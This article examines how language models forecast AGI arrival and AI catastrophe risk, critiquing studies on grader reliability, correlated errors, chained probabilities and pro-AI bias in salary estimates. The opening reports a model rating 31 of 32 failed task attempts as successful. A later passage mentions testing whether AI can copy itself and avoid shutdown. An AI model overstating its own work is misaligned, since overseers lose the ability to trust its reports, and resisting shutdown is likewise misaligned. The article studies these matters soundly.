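Observing a model at work gives better evidence of how well it will do than asking it, even when nobody knows the right answers. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had four older models make predictions from 31 datasets on subjects such as health and income. The smaller models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, had no relation to their results, and GPT-4o's had only a weak one. The spread of GPT-4o's predictions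 was a much better guide, accounting for about 60% of the variation in its performance between datasets.

Tests of a dangerous capability need an independent check of the results, because a model can also misjudge its finished work. On one terminal task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was. Such tests also need repeated attempts, because a single try at that task would probably have missed the ability. Even 32 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% (a one-sided 95% limit). A lower rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since a 5% chance of success per independent attempt gives an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts.

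## Asking models when artificial general intelligence will arrive

Researchers can check a model's estimate of its own success within hours, but they have to wait until the predicted date has passed to check its estimate of when AGI will arrive. Comparing that estimate with human experts' forecasts in the meantime is a weak test, because those forecasts are probably in the model's training data.

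### Sixteen models in 2024

Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *AI Predicts AGI*, asked 16 leading models for the probability of AGI by late 2030. They released the study in December 2024, but the prompt gave the date as 12 July 2024, and newer models have since replaced the 16. The prompt cast each model as a superforecaster and asked for its reasoning, a mathematical model and a probability. AGI would count as achieved if any one of three things happened:

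- An AI system wins a journalism prize under a human pen name, with work that no human has edited.
- An AI system works with cancer researchers who don't know it is an AI, and discovers a novel treatment.
- An AI agent runs a multinational company for a full financial year without human intervention, and the company makes record profits.

The first could happen without anything that most people would call AGI.

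| Probability of AGI by late 2030 | Models |
|---|---|
| 38–47.6% | pplx-70b-online (47.6%), GPT-4o (45%), Yi-Large (38%) |
| 12–15% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and four others |
| 3–8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Reka Core (3%) and five others |

The abstract of *AI Predicts AGI* reports a median estimate of 12.5% and lists GPT-4o's estimate as the highest. In the paper's table, the median is 12.25% and the highest estimate is from pplx-70b-online, a Perplexity model.

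Davide and colleagues also put a "base rate" of 1% in the prompt, without explaining where it came from or whether it applied per year. Nine models started from this 1% and adjusted it for other evidence using Bayes' rule. Moving from 1% to 3%, as Reka Core did, takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 3, and moving to 47.6% takes evidence that multiplies them by about 90. Phi-3-Medium, a small Microsoft model, seems to have treated the figure as a yearly rate. A constant 1% a year for six and a half years gives 1 − *e*^(−0.01 × 6.5), or 6.3%, which was its answer. That estimate probably came from the prompt rather than from information about AI in the model's training.

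Every model then graded all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria such as structure, context and choice of statistical model. Davide and colleagues report an agreement among the graders of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and call this a high level of consistency. But the figure describes the average of all 16 graders. For a single grader it was only 0.20. If single graders agree at a level *r*, the average of *n* graders has a reliability of

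*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

which is 0.80 for *r* = 0.20 and *n* = 16. Averaging can thus produce a high figure from graders who mostly disagree. One of them, Qwen2, gave 14 of the 16 forecasts the same average grade.

The grades don't measure accuracy either. The best ones went to pplx-70b-online, whose forecast was the furthest from the expert survey that Davide and colleagues used for comparison. They also list "expert scores" for the forecasts, which they calculated from the distance between each forecast and the survey's figure, not from grades given by experts.

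### What a match with experts can show

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In their abstract, Davide and colleagues describe the models' estimates as closely aligned with the survey's 10% figure, but they later acknowledge that a direct comparison is not appropriate because the models and the researchers had different instructions.

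The concession is right, because the two deadlines are three years apart and doing every task better than people is much harder than winning a journalism prize. The median also doesn't show how much the models differed. Only three of the 16 gave estimates within three percentage points of 10%.

The models' forecasts would have looked far too optimistic if compared with the answers to another question in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, although this is nearly the same event as machines doing every task. Answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who named a probability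 for a given year.

Even an exact match would not have shown whether a model had good judgement, because a model could have reached 10% either by weighing the evidence or by recalling the survey. Recalling the 2022 edition, in which researchers gave a 10% chance by 2029, would have been enough. And if the experts are wrong, as they have often been about AI benchmarks, a model that matches them is wrong too.

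The study's design also encouraged models to repeat existing forecasts. The prompt included an instruction to examine other forecasts, and one of the nine grading criteria rewarded reporting "other pertinent forecasts". Seven of the 16 models discussed recent predictions, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029.

### Newer models and the forecasts they cite

Most estimates from newer models are informal. Opper, an AI software vendor, runs polls in which several models choose from a list of answers, then sometimes read each other's arguments and vote again. In one *AI Roundtable Debate* on Opper's site, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose 2030 for AGI, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 2029, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5 chose 2028.

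These answers are not stable, so a single poll is a poor guide to what Claude Opus 4.6 expects. In another Opper debate, it voted for 2040 and explained why the arguments for 2030 had not convinced it. In a third, it argued for 5 to 10 years. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, it and five other models chose "within 50 years", and the group rejected a 10-year timeline as too aggressive. The questions and the options differed between polls, which may explain some of the changes.

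The models often cite published forecasts as reasons for their answers, sometimes inaccurately. In one Opper poll, Grok 4.1 Fast cited a median of about 2032 from Metaculus and about 2040 from AI Impacts, the group behind the expert survey. But the survey's three editions gave 50% dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047 for machines doing every task. In another Opper poll, a model gave the Metaculus date as about 2029.

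Human checking doesn't remove every mistake of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews AGI forecasts for RAND, a US research organisation. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the text, and the human researchers checked and revised it. The review correctly gives the survey's date of 2116 for full automation of labour, but says that this requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's instructions to respondents had excluded deployment: "Think feasibility, not adoption." It isn't clear whether a model or a person introduced the error, but later models may learn it from the review.

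*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled study of 2026 models, includes a question about AGI but uses it to test whether naming a company changes the answer.

### How to tell judgement from repetition

Comparing models whose training ended just before and just after a new survey came out could help show whether they repeat survey results. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If models trained before the newer survey came out gave dates around 2060 and those trained after it gave dates around 2047, they would probably be repeating the surveys. Their training cutoffs would have to be only a few months apart, because AI also advances over longer periods and a good forecaster would change its date anyway. This is hard to arrange because training cutoffs are uncertain.

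The survey's odd result about occupations allows a simpler test. A forecaster reasoning from evidence about AI should give similar dates for "every task" and "every occupation". A model that answers about 2047 for tasks and about 2116 for occupations is almost certainly drawing on the survey. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, since the wording that misled the researchers could also mislead a model.

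Experimenters can also ask questions for which no forecast exists. Davide and colleagues' three conditions are good candidates, because few people are likely to have published a probability for any of them. Asking about each condition separately would also test consistency. If the journalism prize alone is enough to count as AGI, a model that gives the prize a 30% chance should give AGI at least 30%. If it gives AGI 12%, it has probably attached a familiar number to the term "AGI" without taking the conditions into account.

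Another approach is to change the survey's figure in the prompt. Suppose a model answers 12% when told that experts gave 10%, and 36% when told that they gave 40%. Its answer has moved 24 points for a 30-point change, a ratio of 0.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the answer moves as far as the survey figure does, and a ratio of 0 would mean that the figure has no effect. A high ratio does not prove that the model is copying, because the opinion of 2,778 researchers is real evidence. Experimenters should therefore also vary the quality of the survey, for example by telling the model that only 12 people took part. If the model is weighing the survey as evidence, its answer should then move less. The 2024 study also supplied a figure, a 1% base rate, but gave the same one to all 16 models.

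Finally, a model's reasons for its date may imply a prediction that researchers can check sooner, though most of the reasons in the 2024 study did not. Four models compared AGI with the development of the internet, four with nuclear energy, and four cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. None of these comparisons implies a prediction that researchers could check before 2030. If a model forecasts a late date because AI struggles with long tasks, it should also forecast slow growth in METR's time horizons, which researchers can check within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey round in which human panellists answered both kinds of question, and models could take the same survey. A very bad one-year forecast would undermine a model's reason for its AGI date, though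 a good one would not prove the date right.

### Why many models may count as few opinions

Asking 16 models seems safer than asking one, because their mistakes might cancel out. How far they cancel depends on how similar the mistakes are. Suppose that each of *n* forecasters makes errors with variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average error is then

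*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

For independent forecasters it would be *σ*²/*n*. The panel is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For 16 models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 16/(1 + 15 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 3 models | Effective number, 16 models | Limit as models are added |
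|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand models would be worth less than two independent ones.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with the 0.1–0.3 that earlier research found for people, and concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

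That conclusion is too strong, because measuring errors this way makes any two forecasters look alike. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, and both forecasters face the same outcome. Suppose two people answer 30% or 70% by tossing separate coins, on questions that resolve Yes half the time. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because both are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Correlating the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No would remove this effect. Spiro also didn't measure the human correlation on the same questions, so the comparison with people is unreliable.

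Other evidence also suggests that models share mistakes. In Kaddour and colleagues' software tests, the verdicts that three companies' models agreed on were mostly wrong. But nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts about AGI, so the effective number of 1.2 is best read as illustrating what a high correlation would do.

Spiro also compared the models' errors on each subject with those of human forecasters on Metaculus. The models tended to overestimate the chance of a Yes on the same subjects as people had before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, people overestimated it by an average of 25.0 percentage points and the models by 24.9. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training data.

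This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The correlation is based on five subjects and could be due to chance (p = 0.053). Only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology. Because people and models were judged against the same outcomes, a run of unexpected Nos on one subject makes both sets of forecasts look too high. After ChatGPT's launch the correlation was −0.28, which may also be noise. The models were old, answered after the events and could not explain their reasoning, and Spiro used a single prompt.

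The spread of the models' answers reflects only the errors they don't share, so it won't reveal any shared errors. The 16 estimates in the 2024 study average 15.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 14.1/√16, or about 3.5 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8 and the answers had the same spread, it would be about 28 points.

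### Current human estimates

Human forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because the forecasters define it differently.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, by Metaculus's own criteria | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, 2026 | Superintelligence | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, by Metaculus's own criteria | October 2032 |
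| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

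The Forecasting Research Institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that condition is roughly a 40% chance overall, so the date by which the experts would give AGI a 50% chance overall would be later than 2050. Comparing 2050 directly with Metaculus's 2032 therefore understates the disagreement.

The institute's AGI question also depends on whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Forecasts of what a panel will think are easy to misreport. For example, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. According to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute originally presented this figure as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected its report,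 but a model trained on the original could repeat the error.

Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus has to define AGI by a list of checkable criteria, which makes it easier to reach and probably makes the dates earlier. But the AI Futures Project and the institute's experts disagree about how fast AI will advance as well as about definitions. The project uses a demanding standard, AI that matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is harder still. Its model nevertheless gives a date about 20 years before the institute's experts expect AGI.

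In Opper's poll, models chose dates from 2028 to 2030, far earlier than the surveyed researchers' dates, so the models were not simply repeating that survey, though they could still be repeating other forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, notes that in January 2025 the leaders of AI companies put a 25% chance on AGI by 2026. Published dates range from the 2020s to 2116, so almost any answer a model gives will match some expert's forecast.

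## Asking models how likely an AI catastrophe is

Models have also estimated the probability that AI will end in disaster, and their published answers range from 1% to more than 60%. In March 2024, the forum post *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk* asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet how likely a future superintelligence was to harm humanity if people did not radically change their priorities. Claude answered 30–50%, citing the views of "Eliezer Yudkowsky and others", though Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the field. Repeating the exercise in a new session produced no estimate.

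In another conversation from 2024, the larger Claude Opus multiplied four factors to estimate a 15–27% chance of severe harm, then raised the range to 30–40% to allow for "general uncertainty". More uncertainty would normally widen a range in both directions, but the new range was entirely above the original.

Newer models' estimates also vary widely with the question. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's answers in four informal polls: Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity*, Opper's *What is your p(doom)* (shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe) and two untitled ones.

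| Question | Claude Opus 4.6's answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI end humanity? | 10% |
| Will humanity go extinct from any cause within 100 years? | 25% |
| Will superintelligent AI cause extinction or permanent disempowerment? | 26–50% |
| What does your own mathematical model give for catastrophic, existential or suffering risks from advanced AI? | 63% |

These answers may be consistent, because each question describes a different event. But each is a single answer, and in the first poll the models had read one another's arguments, so the polls only illustrate how much the estimates can vary.

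### One question to 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) ran a more controlled test with 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk asked them how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question copied word for word from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The models had no web access. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, and Kauk averaged the five answers.

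| Who answered | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5–15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0–70% |

The models' estimates varied far less than the researchers', with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points compared with 23.0. A little of this difference arises because each model's estimate is an average of five answers, whereas each researcher answered only once. Kauk's reliability figures (0.54 for a single answer, 0.85 for an average of five) imply that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 × √(0.85/0.54), or 5.8 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

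The 241 answers are not independent judgements, and about 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. But the models can't simply have copied the survey's result for this question, since 10% is neither the researchers' median nor their mean. Kauk suggests that the 10% figure reflects an average of what people have written, modified by later training, which is plausible but untested.

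The prompt may have raised the estimates. In the same message, Kauk asked for the most likely cause of a catastrophe and described four: malicious use, competitive pressure, failures within organisations, and loss of control over AI. The models chose loss of control in 88% of answers. These descriptions, which mentioned bioterrorism and deceptive AI, were in the prompt before the models gave a number, while the survey question contained no such list. Running the prompt without the list would show whether it affects the estimates.

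More expensive models gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical analysis, a typical estimate rises from 7.0% for a model that costs $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) to 13.2% for one that costs $16. Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher. More reasoning barely changed the estimate, though it raised the upper end of the models' 90% intervals. Price is only a rough guide to ability, and a more capable model may just be better at recalling what worried experts have written, so the price result does not establish that more capable models recognise more danger.

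### What moves the number

A consistent forecaster must give "extinction or disempowerment" at least as high a probability as extinction alone. Claude Opus 4.6's answers meet this condition, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast chose 10% for extinction and "1–10%" for extinction or disempowerment. Taken literally, those answers are consistent only if the second probability is exactly 10%, which leaves no chance that people survive but permanently lose control.

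The answer options may explain why five of the six models chose 10% for extinction. Opper offered 3%, 10% and 25% as neighbouring choices, so 10% was the closest option for any estimate from 7% to 17%. The five models' underlying estimates could therefore have differed by a factor of more than two.

Answer options may affect people too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the survey question, with ranges to choose from. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. The ranges are only one possible cause of the difference, because the audience had chosen to attend and the wording differed slightly.

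The time span also matters, and Kauk's question has no deadline. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over 75 years would be about 1.4% over ten years. People don't always handle such limits consistently. Grace and colleagues gave each researcher one of three questions: the general one that Kauk used, one limited to the next 100 years, and one limited to human inability to control AI. The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for at least one of the narrower questions, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the general one that includes it.

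Such surveys can also influence a model's answer. In Opper's extinction poll, five of the six models referred to expert surveys, and four of those five cited medians of 5–10%. Kimi K2.5 gave these figures as one reason for lowering its answer from 25% to 10%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, however, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objects that one survey's organisers left out conferences devoted to AI ethics. She ignored her invitation and suspects that others who do the same may skew the results.

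Developers also train models in how to answer contested questions, including whether to give a number. This might be why Claude Sonnet gave an estimate in one session and none in the next, though chance could also explain it. Refusals were rare in Kauk's study, at most 40 of 3,330 requests (1.2%). But a model that has learned to answer such questions may also have learned to give moderate answers. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training, and Kauk tested only finished models.

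### Multiplying a chain of steps

Many estimates break the catastrophe into steps. For example, someone builds a superintelligent AI, its goals conflict with human interests, and nobody manages to contain it. If every step has to happen, the probability of catastrophe is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. The table shows the results for six steps with equal probabilities.

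| Probability of each step | Catastrophe, if it takes all six steps to cause it | Catastrophe, if it takes all six steps to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 95% |

Few people can say whether a step deserves a probability of 0.7 or 0.8, yet using 0.8 instead of 0.7 for every step raises the answer in the middle column from 12% to 26%. Whether the chain leads to catastrophe or to safety matters even more. The estimated risk tends to be low when someone lists six things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and high when they list six that must go right to prevent one.

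Some models estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe, and others by multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed to avoid it. In one poll, Opper asked models to build their own mathematical model of the risk without using expert opinion. The median of 49 answers was 21%. GPT-5.5 multiplied the probabilities of five things that must go wrong and reported 14%. Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that aligning an AI (giving it goals that match human interests) requires solving five problems, each with a 70% chance of success. The chance of solving all five is 17%, which it rounded up to 20%, so its main scenario began with an 80% chance of failure.

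Comparing two of the chains shows how much the choice of steps can matter.

| Step | GLM 5 | Qwen3.7 Plus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Superintelligence follows within ten years | 0.40 | not included | 2.5 |
| The AI is misaligned | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Misalignment leads to catastrophe | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| **Result** | **4.2%** | **60.6%** | **14.4** |

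Leaving out a step is the same as giving it a probability of 1, so the missing step adds as much to the gap between these two models as their disagreement about misalignment does.

An estimate based on a chain of premises can miss catastrophes that happen without all the premises being true. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses such a chain and warns that its result is a lower bound for this reason. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four factors and notes that apparently nobody has yet asked experts to estimate them, which would leave no expert figures to check a model's inputs against.

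Some of the models in Opper's poll also got the arithmetic wrong, and others changed their result after calculating it, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5.5 pro reported 1% because it made one intermediate value 27 times too small. Its formula and inputs give about 24%. Kimi K2.5 Fast calculated 58% and then cut it to 27% on the grounds that two of its causes might overlap. With its inputs, even complete overlap would only have lowered the result to 54%. Grok 4 raised its result from 7.8% to 12%.

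The instructions did not set a time span, and the models used spans from about 30 years to a century, so the median of 21% combines estimates for different periods.

### How far people disagree

Prominent people's estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who calls all such figures wild guesses.

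*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, studied why people disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading about the question and discussing it.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, leaving the medians a factor of about 170 apart. Rosenberg and colleagues had picked people who disagreed strongly, so this gap is not typical. But the result shows that discussion may not settle the matter even when, as here, both sides can summarise each other's arguments well.

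The groups also agreed on more than a reader might expect from the headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. When asked how likely a wider set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

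The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Metaculus's standard prompt for its forecasting bots includes the sceptics' assumption, so a model that follows it starts out closer to the sceptics' view.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) links part of the disagreement to how familiar experts are with the arguments about AI safety. The arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. There is no human consensus in either case, and Kauk warns that the models' narrow range of estimates around 10% may give the impression that there is one.

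### Does a good short-term record help?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests whether either of the two sides has forecast better so far, which would be a reason to trust it. It uses the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 38 of 172 questions had resolved. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

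The test could easily have missed a real relationship, because accuracy hardly differed between the groups of participants and only some of the questions concerned AI. On four AI results, the subject experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. All four results involved rapid progress, so the experts, who were also more worried about AI, may have done better because they expected AI to advance quickly rather than because they judged its dangers better.

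The best bots are now about as accurate as professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but this is little evidence that their catastrophe estimates are right. If equally accurate people can give very different probabilities of catastrophe, equally accurate models can too.

How models reason about short-term questions gives a more specific reason for caution. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared FutureSearch's own system with agents that run on leading models. The questions dated from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year, and the agents searched a saved collection of web pages that contained nothing later. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked ten forecasting habits by how prominent they were in each written explanation. The table shows how often three of these habits ranked in the top three.

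| | FutureSearch's system | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways the forecast could fail | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Surprises | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The leading models rarely emphasized surprises or ways they could be wrong, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of FutureSearch's system. Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, acknowledges that nobody knows whether one caused the other. FutureSearch's system uses a fixed format for its explanations, with a section for the strongest arguments on each side, so part of the difference in emphasis may come from the format. Its accuracy may also come from other techniques, such as combining several forecasts. A simple average of four runs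 by the other agents scored 0.125, which closes roughly 40% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and FutureSearch's system.

Schwarz also adds up the percentages for the three habits and writes that the system's explanations focus on them 61% of the time. This overstates the share, because an explanation with two of the habits in its top three is counted twice.

Human experts reviewed 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. Two kinds of error could easily affect catastrophe estimates:

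- **Dismissing a milder outcome along with an extreme one.** The model would argue that the most extreme version of an event was unlikely and then lower its estimate for a milder version too. On AI risk, it might argue that killing every human is very hard and then give a low probability to loss of control, which doesn't require killing anyone.
- **Misjudging whether leaders will do what they say.** A Nigerian lecturers' union had threatened a long strike, and its president said there would be "no going back". Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance of a nationwide strike of at least a week at 72%, but the union reached an agreement with the government instead. An estimate of AI risk depends partly on similar judgements, such as whether companies will keep promises to stop if their systems become dangerous.

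### Finding disputed steps and early signs

A model's probability of catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk, but its reasoning can help people see where they disagree. Someone who compares the GLM 5 and Qwen3.7 Plus chains can ignore the small difference over AGI and look for evidence on misalignment, or on whether superintelligence would follow quickly. It also makes sense to ask a model how its estimate could be too low and how it could be too high, since models seldom stress this unprompted.

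Models could also suggest early signs that would change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants look for questions that would mostly resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that knowing the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap between a worried participant and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement in place.

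The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics' best questions were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group's were mostly about progress in alignment research. A model's list of early signs should therefore identify whose view each sign would change.

Its numbers for each sign should also fit together. If *C* is the early sign and *U* is the catastrophe, then

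P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + (1 − P(*C*)) × P(*U* | not *C*).

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant thinks a reassuring sign is 20% likely, and would put the risk at 6.2% if the sign appeared and 29.7% if it did not. Weighting each risk by its probability gives 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%, which matches the participant's overall estimate. If a model's three numbers give 25% but it states an overall risk of 10%, at least one of the four figures is wrong.

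This kind of check can be done before the outcome is known. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that agents with more consistent forecasts also tend to be more accurate. Consistency is not enough, because a model that answered 10% whether or not each early sign appeared would pass the check without helping anyone decide what to watch for. Rosenberg and colleagues published their method of scoring early signs and invited readers to find better signs. Models could propose hundreds, and the same scoring would show whether people on either side find any of them more informative than the question about METR.

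## How estimates change when the question names AI or the model's developer

Researchers can also test a forecast before the outcome is known by changing one irrelevant detail in the question and comparing the answers, which is called a counterfactual prompt test. If a model gives a lower probability of a crash in AI investment when the user mentions Anthropic than when the user mentions OpenAI, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

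### What the test can reveal

Suppose a model's average answer to a question that names company *X* is

*A*ₓ = *T* + *E* + *B*ₓ

where *T* is the best answer anyone could give on the available evidence, *E* is the model's general error on the question, and *B*ₓ is the effect of the name. The difference between the answers for companies *X* and *Y* is then

*A*ₓ − *A*ᵧ = *B*ₓ − *B*ᵧ.

*T* and *E* cancel, so researchers don't need to know either. For the same reason, they can't infer *T* from the difference. If a model answers 45% with one name and 50% with the other, the best answer might be 45%, 50% or 20%. Researchers also can't tell from the difference whether one name lowers the answer or the other raises it.

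Comparing one answer to a question that includes the name with one answer to a version that omits it proves little, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. If those answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two single answers has a standard error of about 14 points, which is too large to detect a three-point bias. With 1,000 answers to each version, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points, which is small enough to detect the bias, but nobody can tell which individual answers the name affected.

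The changed detail also has to be irrelevant to the answer. It is easy to argue that a company's name is irrelevant to a question about the whole industry, but harder to argue that a job title is irrelevant to a question about pay.

### Recommendations and salaries

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models on the same tasks to see whether they favour AI as a subject. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. They had no web access and did little or no reasoning before they answered.

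One task was to recommend five options, ranked from strongest to weakest. The 100 prompts were 20 questions, each worded five ways. AI appeared in 75% of the 1,100 lists, usually in first place.

| Subject | Lists that included AI | Average position of AI when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Fields and skills to study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investments | 41% | 1.32 |

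Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often good advice should include AI. Their prompts all asked for the best or most promising current options, and other work they cite found that such wording made models recommend AI more often. They also counted AI recommendations broadly, so a bookkeeping app described as "AI-powered" would qualify, which may explain part of the 99% for startups.

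Salary estimates can be compared with an official record. Trabelsi and colleagues used US government files on H-1B visas, which allow employers to hire skilled foreign workers. A model sorted the job titles into AI and non-AI, and a human expert who could not see its labels agreed on 190 of 200. The researchers then matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 non-AI jobs that had the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level (an official grade based on skill and experience).

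On average, the models' estimates were 11.0% above the recorded figure for AI jobs and 3.5% above it for the other jobs. The gap was 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.8). All 11 models had a gap in the same direction, from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Matched jobs can still differ in other ways, so Trabelsi and colleagues also swapped the titles in 495 pairs of one AI job and one non-AI job. Each model estimated the salary for both titles with both sets of details. With everything else in the prompt unchanged, the AI title raised the estimate by an average of 10.2% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 11.4%).

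### Is a higher salary a reasonable inference?

AI jobs pay more, so a higher estimate for a machine-learning engineer than for a software developer is a bias only if the difference is larger than the facts justify. The models' estimates were 10.2% higher for the AI jobs, but the recorded pay in the 495 pairs was only 2.7% higher. The models therefore raised their estimates about 7.3% more than the records support (1.102/1.027 ≈ 1.073).

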